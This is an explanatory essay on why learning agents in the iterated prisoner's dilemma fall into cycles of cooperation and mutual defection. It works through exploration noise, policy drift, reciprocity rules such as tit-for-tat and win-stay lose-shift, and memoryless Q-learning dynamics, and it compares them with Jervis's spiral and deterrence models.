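# Exploration noise and changing policies as false sources of retaliation cycles in multi-agent learning

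## What is a retaliation cycle, and when is it spurious?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) is the branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, share an environment and learn from the rewards that follow their actions. When the agents' interests partly conflict, they sometimes fall into a retaliation cycle, in which cooperation breaks down, both sides harm each other, cooperation returns after a while, and the pattern repeats. This resembles a feud, and one influential account of feuds between states traces them to each side misjudging the other's intentions. Learning agents can produce the same pattern without judging anyone's intentions, because some of their moves are random by design and the rules they act by keep changing while they play.

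Retaliation cycles are usually studied in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a game that the same two players repeat for many rounds. In each round, both players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The points are as follows, with player A's first.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever B does, A earns one point more in that round by defecting (4 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0). But if both players defect, they get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Jervis (1978) used the game to model relations between states. He pointed out that defection is the only rational choice if the players meet once, but not if they meet indefinitely. When the game is repeated, each side's expectations of the other start to matter.

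### One log, four explanations

Here is an invented log of 24 rounds between two learning agents.

| Rounds | Agent A | Agent B | Points per round (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | cooperates | cooperates | 3, 3 |
| 6 | cooperates | defects | 0, 4 |
| 7–12 | defects | defects | 1, 1 |
| 13–16 | cooperates | cooperates | 3, 3 |
| 17 | defects | cooperates | 4, 0 |
| 18–24 | defects | defects | 1, 1 |

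Each agent ends with 44 points, against the 72 that unbroken cooperation would have brought. What went wrong?

Suppose two agents, A and B, both follow grim trigger, which means each cooperates until someone defects and then keeps defecting. Suppose also that their memory clears after round 12, when one episode ends and the next begins. In round 6, B defects as a random trial move, called an exploratory defection. Grim trigger then has both agents defect until their memory clears. A's own random defection in round 17 starts mutual defection again. The two random moves lead to thirteen rounds of mutual defection, and such a chain of answering defections is called an echo.

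Or suppose that none of these moves was random, and that the log keeps only every thousandth round of a long training run. B's rule of play could have drifted towards defection because A cooperated so reliably. A's rule then shifted towards defection too, because cooperation no longer scored well, and a long run of rounds at 1 point each moved both rules back towards cooperation. This is a co-adaptation cycle, in which each agent keeps adjusting to the other's latest rule.

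A third reading is that the mutual defection is deliberate punishment that deters defection, and that the peaceful rounds depend on it. B gained 1 point by defecting in round 6 and then lost 2 points in each of the next six rounds, which left it 11 points worse off than if it had kept cooperating. The agents may have learned to punish because punishment leaves a defector worse off.

The last possibility is a misperception spiral, in which A acts on an estimate of B's goals. B defects by accident or as a precaution, but A mistakes this for hostility and defects to protect itself. B then concludes that A is hostile.

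The 24 rounds don't favour any one of these accounts over the others. Historians face the same difficulty. In *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, Jervis (2001) observed that the same hostile acts can come from hope of gain or from fear of loss, so behaviour alone rarely settles the motive and scholars have to consult the archives. An experimenter with learning agents has an advantage over the historian, being able to inspect the program's stored values and random draws and run the same history again. But using these records requires knowing what they contain.

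### How the agents learn

*A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) defines a policy as a mapping from states to action probabilities. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the state is whatever the agent observes before it moves, commonly the pair of moves from the previous round. An agent with no memory has only one state, so its policy is a single probability of cooperating.

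Q-learning is one of the simplest ways to arrive at a policy. The agent keeps a table with an estimated value Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s. After taking the action, receiving reward r and landing in a new state s′, it revises one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the new state. The learning rate α sets how far the old estimate moves towards the new evidence, and the discount γ sets how much future rewards count relative to immediate ones. Suppose α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9. An agent used to unbroken mutual cooperation, with a reward of 3 each round, values cooperating at 3 + 0.9 × 3 + 0.81 × 3 + … = 30. Then the partner defects. The agent's reward is 0, and suppose the best action in the new state ("I cooperated, the other defected") has an estimated value of 20. The new evidence is therefore 0 + 0.9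 × 20 = 18. The estimate for cooperating moves a tenth of the way from 30 to 18, ending at 28.8, and the agent's other estimates stay the same.

Designers add exploration because an agent that always took its highest-valued action would never find out whether the alternatives had improved. Under ε-greedy exploration, the agent plays a uniformly random action with probability ε and its highest-valued action otherwise. With two actions, half of the random draws select the action it would have taken anyway, so at ε = 0.1 an agent whose policy is to cooperate still defects in 5 per cent of rounds. When two such agents play each other, the chance that at least one defects in a given round is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75 per cent, so exploration alone causes a defection about once every ten rounds.

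The other complication comes from the partner's learning. Standard methods for a single learner assume a stationary environment, in which the same action in the same state keeps the same expected reward over time. Another learner breaks that assumption. An agent that always cooperates earns 3 a round against a partner that copies its last move (tit-for-tat), but if the partner's policy later changes to constant defection, the same behaviour earns 0. Non-stationarity means that the agent's learning problem changes because the other agents are changing. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, point out that it removes the convergence guarantees of single-agent algorithms. The agent can also cause it. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, call non-stationarity endogenous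 when a policy, once in use, induces the adaptations that change the problem. In the co-adaptation story, for example, A's dependable cooperation makes defection profitable for B.

A log of play therefore mixes two timescales. Lin and colleagues count them separately, using t for moves within a game and k for policy updates. If A follows grim trigger, its switch from cooperation to defection between rounds 6 and 7 involves no change of policy, because grim trigger always prescribed defection after a defection. In a co-adaptation cycle, the policy itself has changed, and A would now move differently after the same history. The distinction is somewhat less clear in Q-learning because the table updates after every round, but the highest-valued action changes only when one estimate overtakes another. The fall from 30 to 28.8 does not change A's policy if the estimate for defecting in that state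 is 25.

### What theories of misread intentions predict

The vocabulary of escalation through mistrust comes largely from international relations, where its terms are more exact than in loose use. Van Evera writes in *Three Types of Spirals* that "spiral" commonly refers to any conflict process that feeds on itself. The spiral *model* is a narrower claim about why the conflict feeds on itself.

Jervis's *War and Misperception* (1988) describes the spiral model, in which two states exaggerate each other's hostility although their differences can be bridged. Each wrongly sees the other as a menace to its vital interests, so it relies on threats to keep the peace and neglects conciliation. The threats confirm the other's fears and make matters worse. According to an MIT OpenCourseWare teaching handout, *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, the side that made the threat then concludes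 that it was too mild and adds another. The model predicts that tension eases after a concession, though this may take a while because a frightened state can suspect that a friendly gesture is a trick to make it lower its guard, as Jervis noted of the Cold War.

The deterrence model, which Jervis also calls the World War II model, starts from the opposite error. One state really is aggressive, and it underestimates how willing the states content with the existing order are to fight. The model predicts that the aggressor will take a concession as evidence of weakness and demand more, but will show restraint after a firm and credible threat. The MIT OpenCourseWare handout adds that the aggressor, after seeing its opponent retreat once, may dismiss a later threat that the opponent intends to carry out, and go too far.

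The two models recommend opposite policies, and Jervis thinks their supporters disagree mainly about what particular states want. He also warns that a pattern of escalation is not enough to show that the spiral model applies. Tension between the United States and Japan rose step by step through the 1930s, up to the oil embargo and Pearl Harbor, but in his view the spiral model is the wrong explanation. Although there were misperceptions, the exchange of threats mostly revealed goals that were incompatible from the start, because Japan preferred to risk defeat rather than give up dominance of China.

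The warning needs to go further for learning agents, because a Q-learner can reproduce the responses in both models without having any beliefs about other agents. Against an agent that always cooperates, it learns to favour defection, which brings 4 a round where cooperation brings 3. It therefore exploits concessions, as the deterrence model predicts an aggressor will. Against an agent that always defects, cooperation brings 0 and defection brings 1, so it learns to answer hostility with hostility, as in a spiral. An agent's reaction to a concession or a threat is thus only weak evidence about what it believes, and it is no evidence that the agent has beliefs at all.

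### When a cycle is spurious

A retaliation cycle is spurious when the conflict is real and harmful but is caused by the learning process rather than by a belief about the other agent. The two agents in the log did lose 28 points each, but they were not quarrelling. Echoes and co-adaptation cycles are spurious in this sense. Misperception spirals are not, and neither is punishment that deters, which is genuine retaliation even though it involves no misreading.

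Real cases can be mixtures. An exploratory defection may set off a punishment that the agents learned because it deters, or an agent's estimate of its partner may be wrong but have no effect on its moves. Jervis handles the same problem in history by asking whether correcting a misperception would have led to peace. Britain and France badly misread Hitler, but Jervis argues that reading him correctly would have made them fight sooner. For two agents, the equivalent test is whether the cycle would stop if their estimates of each other became accurate, and a spurious cycle would not.

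The simplest learners have no estimate of the other agents' policies to correct. Lin and colleagues describe an independent learner as one that adjusts only its own parameters. To compute a best response to the other agents, it would also need an opponent model, which estimates their policies from the history of play. Ordinary Q-learning has no such model. Its value for cooperating depends on how often the partner cooperates, but not on why the partner sometimes defects. For an agent with no memory and γ = 0, that value stays near 3 times the partner's rate of cooperation, so a value of 2.7 reflects a partner that defects one round in ten. The partner could be a committed cooperator with ε = 0.2, or an opportunist that defects for an extra point whenever it judges that safe. Both produce the same 2.7, and no other entry in the table represents the partner's aims.

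Such an agent can still be wrong about what an action will earn, since its estimate of 2.7 may be out of date if the partner has changed. But even an opponent model, if the agent has one, predicts moves and need not represent motives. The argument also depends on inspecting what the agent has learned, which is easy for a small table. A large neural network trained on long histories might come to encode something like a guess at its partner's aims, and whether it does has to be tested by experiment.

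The diagnosis matters because the remedies differ. If the agents misread each other, better information should help. Jervis recounts that states have tried to get it by asking their adversaries what they want. But a channel for announcing peaceful intentions will have no effect on two Q-learners whose tables register only the last pair of moves, since no row of the table corresponds to a message. An echo calls for less exploration or a more forgiving rule of reply, and a co-adaptation cycle calls for a change in how, or how fast, the agents update. Conciliation can do harm. Suppose a designer interprets the log as showing two frightened agents and fixes A's policy at unconditional cooperation to reassure B. B goes on learning, and its estimates soon favour defecting for 4 points over cooperating for 3. A's average then falls from 1.8 points a round during the feud to nearly zero.

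## How does one exploratory defection set off a run of punishment?

An echo needs no learning. Suppose that two agents have finished training and their policies no longer change, but exploration is still on at ε = 0.1. Each agent then makes the wrong move with probability 0.05 in every round. Such a slip usually turns an intended cooperation into a defection, but it can also turn an intended defection into cooperation, and some feuds end that way. How long the conflict lasts depends on the rule that the two agents follow. (Whether learning would lead them to any of these rules is a separate matter.)

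### One slip, move by move

In the table, B slips in round 2 and nobody slips again. A's move comes first, with C for cooperate and D for defect.

| Round | Two tit-for-tat players | Two grim-trigger players | Two win-stay lose-shift players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C, C | C, C | C, C |
| 2 (B slips) | C, D | C, D | C, D |
| 3 | D, C | D, D | D, D |
| 4 | C, D | D, D | C, C |
| 5 | D, C | D, D | C, C |
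| 6 | C, D | D, D | C, C |

In round 3, tit-for-tat makes A copy B's defection and B copy A's earlier cooperation. They swap roles in round 4 and keep alternating forever. Each agent averages 2 points a round instead of 3, although both have followed their rule correctly since the slip.

As in the 24-round log, grim trigger has both agents defecting after the slip, B included, at 1 point a round.

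Two agents that use win-stay lose-shift return to cooperation after the slip. B earned 4 points in round 2, which counts as a good payoff, so it defects again in round 3. A earned 0, so it switches to defection. Both now earn 1, which counts as a bad payoff, so both switch and cooperation resumes in round 4. Over rounds 2 and 3, A earns 5 points less and B earns 1 point less than if both had cooperated.

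B's lost point matters because it means the moves that repair an accident also deter deliberate defection. A player who defects on purpose against win-stay lose-shift earns 4 points and then 1, only one point less than the 6 from two rounds of cooperation. The general condition for deterrence, given by Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997) in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition*, is that two rounds of mutual cooperation must be worth more than one successful defection followed by one round of mutual defection. If a lone defector earned 5 points, as in many studies of the game, both options would total 6 and the deterrent would be gone.

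### Why tit-for-tat cooperates only a quarter of the time

In a real run, slips recur. To find the long-run result, Boerlijst and his co-authors treat the game as a Markov chain, where the chances for the next round depend only on the current one. They write a rule as four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of the last round: both cooperated, only the other defected, only I defected, both defected. In that order, tit-for-tat is (1, 0, 1, 0), grim trigger with a one-round memory is (1, 0, 0, 0), and win-stay lose-shift (also called Pavlov) is (1, 0, 0, 1). Slips change each 1 to 0.95 and each 0 to 0.05.

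For two tit-for-tat players, multiplying the two agents' probabilities gives these chances of moving from one pair of moves to the next.

| This round | Next: C, C | Next: C, D | Next: D, C | Next: D, D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, C | 0.9025 | 0.0475 | 0.0475 | 0.0025 |
| C, D | 0.0475 | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.0475 |
| D, C | 0.0475 | 0.9025 | 0.0025 | 0.0475 |
| D, D | 0.0025 | 0.0475 | 0.0475 | 0.9025 |

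In the second row, A has just cooperated and B has just defected, so A's policy now calls for defection and B's for cooperation. The probability that neither deviates is 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, in which case the result is D, C.

Each column adds up to 1, so if the four outcomes each have a share of one quarter in one round, they keep those shares in the next. Since every entry is above zero, this is the only stable division. Mutual cooperation therefore fills 25 per cent of rounds in the long run. The average payoff is (3 + 0 + 4 + 1)/4 = 2 points, the same as two players who toss coins would earn.

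The same holds at any slip rate strictly between zero and one, because each column always contains the same four numbers. Rarer slips lengthen the peaceful spells and the feuds in the same proportion.

Molander (1985) proved in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* that tit-for-tat's performance falls drastically even at arbitrarily low levels of noise. Glynatsi (2017) checked this result in *Another side of Tit For Tat. Verifying an article from the 1980s* by simulating 500-turn matches at a range of noise levels. On average, a tit-for-tat player scored the same against another tit-for-tat player as against a player choosing at random.

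This was a problem for tit-for-tat, the most admired rule in the field. It had won both computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organised around 1980, against 13 and then 62 other programs, but no program's moves went wrong in them. *A new preprint* (2025), a post about a rerun of the second tournament, reports that tit-for-tat still won a large proportion of the many variants of the matches with extra entrants, but it recommends being generous in noisy settings.

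Once the two agents are taking turns defecting, the pattern continues until exactly one of them slips. The probability of this is 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095 per round, so the pattern lasts an average of 1/0.095, or about ten and a half rounds. If the agent whose turn it is to punish cooperates by accident, both have cooperated and mutual cooperation resumes. If the agent whose turn it is to cooperate defects by accident, both have defected, and tit-for-tat keeps them both defecting. The two slips are equally likely, so the alternation is as likely to end in mutual defection as in mutual cooperation.

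Mutual defection also lasts about ten rounds and usually gives way to alternation again. Including time spent in mutual defection, a pair that stops cooperating takes about 31 rounds on average to return to mutual cooperation, which then lasts only about ten. An observer would see long conflicts separated by short periods of cooperation, even though both agents follow fixed rules and only random exploration disrupts their cooperation.

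### The other two pairs

Grim trigger does much worse. Under the strict form, the long-run share of mutual cooperation is zero unless something clears the agents' memory. The one-round version can recover, but only when both agents mean to defect and both slip in the same round. That happens with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or once in 400 rounds. If x is the share of mutual cooperation, then

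x = 0.9025x + 0.0025(1 − x),

which gives x = 0.025, or 2.5 per cent.

In general, the long-run share of rounds spent at peace is half the slip rate, so less exploration means less cooperation in the long run. Peace lasts longer when slips are rare, but the double slip needed to restore it becomes rarer still. Reducing exploration does help when play is divided into short episodes and the agents start each one afresh. In episodes of 12 rounds, 29 per cent pass without a slip at ε = 0.1, compared with 89 per cent at ε = 0.01. Without a slip, neither the echo under tit-for-tat nor the collapse under grim trigger starts.

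Two win-stay lose-shift players always intend the same move as each other. They both mean to cooperate after matching moves and to defect after differing ones. Their moves therefore differ only when exactly one of them slips, in 9.5 per cent of rounds, and match in the other 90.5 per cent. After a match, both cooperate with probability 0.9025. After a mismatch, both cooperate only if both slip. The share of mutual cooperation is

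0.905 × 0.9025 + 0.095 × 0.0025 = 0.817,

or about 82 per cent. Mutual defection takes up another 8.8 per cent, nearly all of it the single round of repair.

Nowak and Sigmund (1993), in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift*, simulated large mixed populations of probabilistic rules under mutation and selection. Win-stay, lose-shift did unexpectedly well, which they credited to two advantages over tit-for-tat: it corrects occasional mistakes, and it exploits unconditional cooperators. Because of the second advantage, an accidental defection can start a run of exploitation that involves no retaliation. If a win-stay, lose-shift player defects by accident against an agent that always cooperates, it earns 4 points and keeps defecting for the same payoff until another slip stops it.

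Win-stay lose-shift is weak against an agent that always defects. It earns 1 point, switches to cooperation, earns 0, and switches back, so it is exploited every second round. Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, concluded from tournaments and population simulations that the rule, also called Pavlov, "is not robust".

These conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because they depend on the opponents and the payoffs. Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2007), in *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?*, worked out which rule takes over a large population of unconditional cooperators, unconditional defectors, tit-for-tat players and win-stay lose-shift players. The result depends on the ratio of the partner's gain from cooperation to the cooperator's loss. Win-stay lose-shift takes over when the ratio is above 2, and unconditional defectors take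 over when it is below 2. Tit-for-tat never takes over, but it helps win-stay lose-shift displace the defectors. In the game used here, a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the partner 3, so the ratio is 3 and win-stay lose-shift should do well. Wu and Axelrod's doubts would matter more if the benefit were smaller.

### Forgiving some defections

Another way to stop a run of punishment is to make tit-for-tat retaliate less often. Generous tit-for-tat always answers cooperation with cooperation, but it also cooperates after some defections, chosen at random. The usual version does so one time in three.

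After B's slip, A retaliates with probability 2/3. If it does, B retaliates in turn with probability 2/3, and so on until one of them forgives. If no further slips occur, the expected number of retaliatory defections is 2/3 + 4/9 + 8/27 + … = 2. With a slip rate of 5 per cent, each agent cooperates in 87.5 per cent of rounds, and both cooperate in about 77 per cent (0.875²).

Generosity lowers a player's score when its partner defects consistently rather than by mistake. Tit-for-tat earns 1 point a round against a constant defector once it has stopped cooperating. Generous tit-for-tat still cooperates in a third of the rounds and earns 0 in each of those, so it averages 0.67, while the defector's average rises from 1 to 2.

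Molander held that a player can add some unconditional generosity without risking exploitation, whereas Timmermans (2021), in *Unbeatable cooperative strategies under noise*, found that the most forgiving rules do best under noise but are also easier to exploit. They mean different things by exploitation. The generous player loses points to a defector, and loses more the more it forgives. But the defector gets 2 points when it could have had 3 by cooperating, so a partner that cares about its own score has no reason to defect. If the generous player forgives a share q of defections, a constant defector averages 1 + 3q points per round, which stays below 3 as long as q is under two thirds. If a lone defector gets 5 points, the limit falls to one third, because a single defection then gains 2 points and the defector must lose more than that in the next round to end up worse off.

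Tournaments mostly favour generosity, though the result depends on who else is playing. In *When in Doubt*, Bendor, Kramer and Stout (1991) ran a tournament with noise in which tit-for-tat did rather poorly and the effective programs generally cooperated more than their partners did. Wu and Axelrod found generous tit-for-tat highly effective against players that had not adapted to noise. *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Harper, Knight and colleagues, 2017) reports a much larger tournament, with 176 programs and a 5 per cent chance that any action would flip. But one of the high-ranking entries there was a version of tit-for-tat that defects for ever after two defections in a row, so harshness can still succeed in a field with plenty of programs to exploit or guard against. The winner was built to allow for noise and belongs to a family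 of programs designed to detect whether a defection was an accident.

### Accepting punishment for one's own slip

Under contrite tit-for-tat, the agent that defected by accident stops the run of punishment by accepting one defection in return and not answering it. Each player has a good or bad standing, and a player is provoked when it is in good standing and the other player is not. The rule is to cooperate except when provoked. Cooperating puts a player in good standing, and defecting puts it in bad standing unless it was provoked.

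In an example from Boerlijst and his co-authors, two contrite players, A and B, are cooperating when B defects by accident and falls into bad standing. In the next round, A defects with good reason and keeps its good standing, while B cooperates and regains its own. Both then cooperate, so the accident leads to only one retaliatory defection. A constant defector gains nothing from this rule, because a player who never cooperates never regains good standing. With a 5 per cent slip rate, two contrite players both cooperate in about 82 per cent of rounds.

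| Rule followed by both agents | Rounds of mutual cooperation | Points per round for each | Points per round against a constant defector that never slips, with no slips of its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 25% | 2.00 | 1 |
| Grim trigger, one-round memory | 2.5% | 1.15 | 1 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 82% | 2.73 | 0.5 |
| Generous tit-for-tat (forgives one in three) | 77% | 2.75 | 0.67 |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | 82% | 2.82 | 1 |

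Contrition seems to offer the best trade-off in the table, and the evidence for it is good. Wu and Axelrod found that it restored cooperation faster than generosity once the other players had adapted to noise, without the risk of exploitation. In *Cooperation in Harsh Environments*, Gevers and Yorke-Smith (2020) compared 12 rules in a spatial version of the game and also found that contrition outperformed generosity when errors were more frequent. They explain that contrite tit-for-tat can take over where there are many defectors, whereas generous rules need other cooperators.

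Contrite tit-for-tat needs more memory than it seems to. Suppose A defected and B cooperated in the last round. Whether B should now retaliate depends on whether A's defection was provoked, and B can't tell that from the last pair of moves. An agent that observes only that pair therefore can't follow contrite tit-for-tat, although it can follow all the other rules in the table.

Contrition also works only with a partner that tracks standing in the same way. Suppose A is contrite, B follows win-stay lose-shift, and B slips. The slip earns B 4 points, so B defects again while A retaliates. Both earn 1, so B switches to cooperation, but B is still in bad standing and A defects once more. That earns B 0, so B switches back to defection just as A returns to cooperation. These three steps repeat until another slip breaks the loop. When slips are very rare, Boerlijst and his co-authors' formula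 gives each player about 2.1 points a round, hardly more than two tit-for-tat players get. Yet each rule repairs slips almost at once when playing against itself.

### Did it happen, or did it only look that way?

All these calculations concern errors of action. B defected, both agents saw it, and their records of play agree, but A cannot see that B's policy had called for cooperation. Exploratory defections are normally errors of this kind, because the environment carries out the random move and then shows each agent what the other actually did.

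In an observation error, B cooperates but A registers a defection. For tit-for-tat players, this has almost the same effect as a slip. If A misreads B's cooperation in round 1, A defects in round 2, and the moves from then on are the same as if A had slipped in round 2. Two tit-for-tat players who never slip but misread each other 5 per cent of the time have the same table of probabilities as before, and the same 25 per cent. Distinguishing the two causes requires a log of what each agent observed and what its policy prescribed, as well as the moves.

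The difference is decisive for contrite tit-for-tat because the rule relies on both players agreeing about who was provoked. Here, A misreads B's move in round 1.

| Round | Real moves (A, B) | According to A's record | According to B's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C, C | B defected without cause | Both cooperated |
| 2 | D, C | A retaliated fairly | A defected without cause |
| 3 | C, D | B defected without cause | B retaliated fairly |
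| 4 | D, C | A retaliated fairly | A defected without cause |

The alternation continues, averaging 2 points a round, until another error interrupts it. Boerlijst and colleagues found that contrite tit-for-tat fared very well in their evolving populations when the only errors were slips, but that it cannot persist once misperceptions also occur.

This case is the closest one here to a misperception spiral, although A is mistaken about a move rather than a motive. Bendor (1993), in *Uncertainty and the Evolution of Cooperation*, calls the conflicts that such errors of inference cause between rules that retaliate but never defect first "vendettas". Correcting A's record of round 1 would prevent the retaliation, whereas after a slip there is no false record to correct.

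Win-stay lose-shift recovers from a misreading as quickly as from a slip. Generous tit-for-tat also copes, because it forgives one defection in three whether or not the players agree about who started. If two players using it each misread 5 per cent of moves and never slip, they still both cooperate in 84 per cent of rounds. *Cooperative Strategies in Low Noise Environments* (1996) reports that the sociologist Peter Kollock also found that a forgiving rule did better than an eye for an eye in simulations where players sometimes misperceived each other's contributions.

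## Can agents with no memory appear to retaliate?

Every rule in the previous section depends on what happened in the last round. Tit-for-tat, for example, copies the partner's last move, so an agent with no record of that move can't follow it. If agents without any such record still switch back and forth between cooperation and conflict, a rule for responding to the last round can't be the cause.

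A Q-learner with only one state has no memory of past moves. Its table holds two values, one for cooperating and one for defecting, and the partner's move affects them only through the points the learner earns.

In this example, the learning rate is 0.1 and the discount is 0, so each agent moves its value for the action it just played a tenth of the way towards the latest reward. After many rounds of mutual cooperation, both agents value cooperation slightly more than defection. Agent A then explores by defecting in round 1, and from round 2 each agent plays the action it values more.

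| Round | Moves (A, B) | A's values afterwards (cooperate, defect) | B's values afterwards (cooperate, defect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 2.85, 2.80 | 2.85, 2.70 |
| 1 | D, C | 2.85, 2.92 | 2.57, 2.70 |
| 2 | D, D | 2.85, 2.73 | 2.57, 2.53 |
| 3 | C, C | 2.87, 2.73 | 2.61, 2.53 |

A earns 4 points by defecting, which makes defecting its preferred action. B earns 0 for cooperating, so it comes to prefer defecting too. Both defect in round 2 and earn 1, which lowers the value they assign to defecting, and they cooperate again in round 3. Two win-stay lose-shift players produce the same sequence after one defects by mistake, but they do it by remembering the last round.

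A's defection did cause B's, but B was not retaliating. B's table has no entry for "the other defected", and anything else that lowered its payoff by the same amount would have had the same effect. The effect also depended on how close B's two values were. If B had valued defecting at 2.50, it would have cooperated again in round 2 and looked more patient. The direction of the effect depends on what the partner is doing. A's defection in round 1 moved B towards defecting because B was cooperating, and A's defection in round 2 moved B towards cooperating because B was defecting.

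### Two values that move at different speeds

To find out what such agents do in the long run, Wunder, Littman and Babes (2010), in *Classes of Multiagent Q-learning Dynamics with ε-greedy Exploration*, let the learning rate shrink towards zero. Each update then becomes tiny, chance averages out, and the values follow smooth equations. The value Q(a) of an action changes at the rate

x(a) · [ R(a) + γ · max Q − Q(a) ]

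Here x(a) is the probability that the agent plays action a, R(a) is the average reward for a against the partner's current play, and max Q is the higher of the agent's two Q-values. One unit of time equals 1/α rounds.

Their prisoner's dilemma has the same payoffs as the game used here. With ε = 0.1, an agent plays its preferred action in 95 per cent of rounds, so that action's value updates 19 times as often as the other one's. If the discount is 0, the equations become:

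| | Value of cooperating changes at | Value of defecting changes at |
|---|---|---|
| Both prefer to cooperate | 0.95 × (2.85 − Q(C)) | 0.05 × (3.85 − Q(D)) |
| Both prefer to defect | 0.05 × (0.15 − Q(C)) | 0.95 × (1.15 − Q(D)) |

During mutual cooperation, the value of cooperating quickly settles near 2.85, while the value of defecting rises slowly towards 3.85 and will eventually exceed it. During mutual defection, the value of defecting falls quickly towards 1.15, while the value of cooperating barely changes.

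Suppose an agent's values for cooperating and defecting are both 2. Under mutual cooperation, the value of cooperating rises by 0.81 per unit of time and the value of defecting by 0.09. Under mutual defection, the value of defecting falls by 0.81 and the value of cooperating by 0.09, so cooperating ends up with the higher value in both cases.

This works only if the two values meet between about 1.21 and 2.79, based on Wunder and colleagues' formulas with these settings. If they meet above that range, the value of defecting soon overtakes the value of cooperating, so cooperation is brief. If they meet below it, the value of cooperating falls faster than the value of defecting, so agents that start with low values end up in permanent mutual defection.

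### Peace, war, domination and rebellion

One of the two agents, here called A, usually changes preference before the other, and Wunder and colleagues divide the resulting cycle into four phases. The cycle would have only two parts if the agents always changed preference together.

| Their name for the phase | Preferred actions | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Peaceful cooperation | Both prefer to cooperate | Exploratory defections raise the value of defecting until it overtakes in A |
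| Aggressive war | A prefers to defect | Both of B's values fall, until neither agent has a clear preference |
| Domination | Neither has a clear preference | Play alternates between mutual cooperation and one agent defecting alone |
| Rebellion | B prefers to defect, and A's two values are tied | A's values fall, until both agents prefer to cooperate again |

When B's two values have met and A is defecting, whichever action B plays earns less than its value. That value drops, so B switches to the other action, whose value then drops too. The two values fall together, and B more often plays the action whose value falls less each time it is played. Suppose both values are 2.5. Cooperating earns B an average of 0.15, which is 2.35 below its value, and defecting earns 1.15, which is 1.35 below. Leaving B's own exploration aside, the values fall at the same speed only if B defects in 2.35/(2.35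 + 1.35), or 64 per cent, of rounds. When the values have fallen to 1.5, the share is 79 per cent. B seems to be losing patience because it defects more often, although A's behaviour has not changed and B keeps no count of A's past defections.

The rebellion also begins at a threshold. Once B's values are low enough, its value for cooperating, which it rarely tries, falls faster than its value for defecting, so defecting keeps the higher value even though A is by then mixing both actions. If the rebellion starts as soon as B's values cross the threshold, it is short and peace follows. A later start makes it longer and can end in permanent mutual defection, which the paper calls total war.

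The name "domination" suggests that A wants to keep B down, and "rebellion" suggests that B no longer tolerates this. The paper also compares the pattern to human conflict and attributes the rebellion to a long-dominated player's reaction. This is harmless as a summary of the curves but misleading as an explanation, because a new agent that had never played A would rebel at the same moment if an experimenter gave it B's two values.

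The cycle never repeats exactly. During domination both agents' values are tied, so each agent's preferred action can change with every update, and very small differences decide which changes first. The paper classifies the result as chaotic, meaning irregular even though the equations contain no randomness. The pattern persists however small the learning rate. Exploration enters these equations only as a small, constant rate of defection, and no single defection starts a conflict, whereas an echo always begins with a particular slip.

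With ε = 0.1 and a discount of 0, the two agents averaged about 2.75 and 2.45 points. The gradient learners run for comparison ended up in mutual defection, which gives 1 point. Two players using tit-for-tat, the best-known rule of reciprocity, average only 2 points in the same game with the same exploration, so the memoryless pair did better despite its periods of defection. Cooperation also lasts longer with less exploration, roughly in proportion to 1/ε.

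### Why both agents make the same mistake

During mutual defection, each agent still values cooperating at what it earned when both cooperated, although cooperating now would earn it almost nothing. The return to mutual cooperation depends on this error. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, explain why two independent learners make it at the same time.

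In their game, each player has 2 dollars and can invest them in a common pool. The pool grows by a factor g, between 1 and 2, and the players split it equally. If both invest, each gets 2g. If neither invests, each keeps 2. If only one invests, the investor gets g and the other player gets 2 + g. At g = 1.5, this is the game used here in different units, since halving all the payoffs and adding 1.5 turns one into the other.

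Banchio and Mantegazza simulated Q-learners with ε = 0.1, α = 0.05 and γ = 0.9, starting from value estimates higher than any return the game could produce. When g was low, the agents learned to defect. When g was high, cooperation was their higher-valued action for most of the last 20,000 of 100,000 rounds, but they switched to defection at unpredictable intervals. Banchio and Mantegazza point out that "retaliatory" strategies cannot explain these switches, because the learners have no memory of past play.

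In their explanation, the cycle starts while both agents are cooperating. Exploratory defections earn high rewards, so the estimated value of defecting rises until one agent switches. The other soon switches too, because cooperating with a defector earns so little. Once both are defecting, the estimated value of defecting falls sharply. Neither agent often tries cooperating, so its estimated value stays close to what it was when both cooperated, and soon exceeds that of defecting again. Both agents return to cooperating at nearly the same time, before either has learned what cooperating with a defector is worth.

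The agents draw their exploratory moves independently, but each one's reward depends on both moves, so their estimates rise and fall together and their errors become correlated. This effect has been called spontaneous coupling.

More exploration weakens the coupling by keeping the neglected value up to date. If both agents start with identical values, cooperation can survive only when ε is below

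1 − √((2 − g)/g).

This critical rate is about 0.18 at g = 1.2, 0.67 at g = 1.8, and 0.42 for the game used here. With ε = 0.5, which is above the critical rate for this game, and both values again at 2, mutual defection lowers the value of cooperating by 0.31 per unit of time and the value of defecting by only 0.19, so nothing brings the agents back to cooperation.

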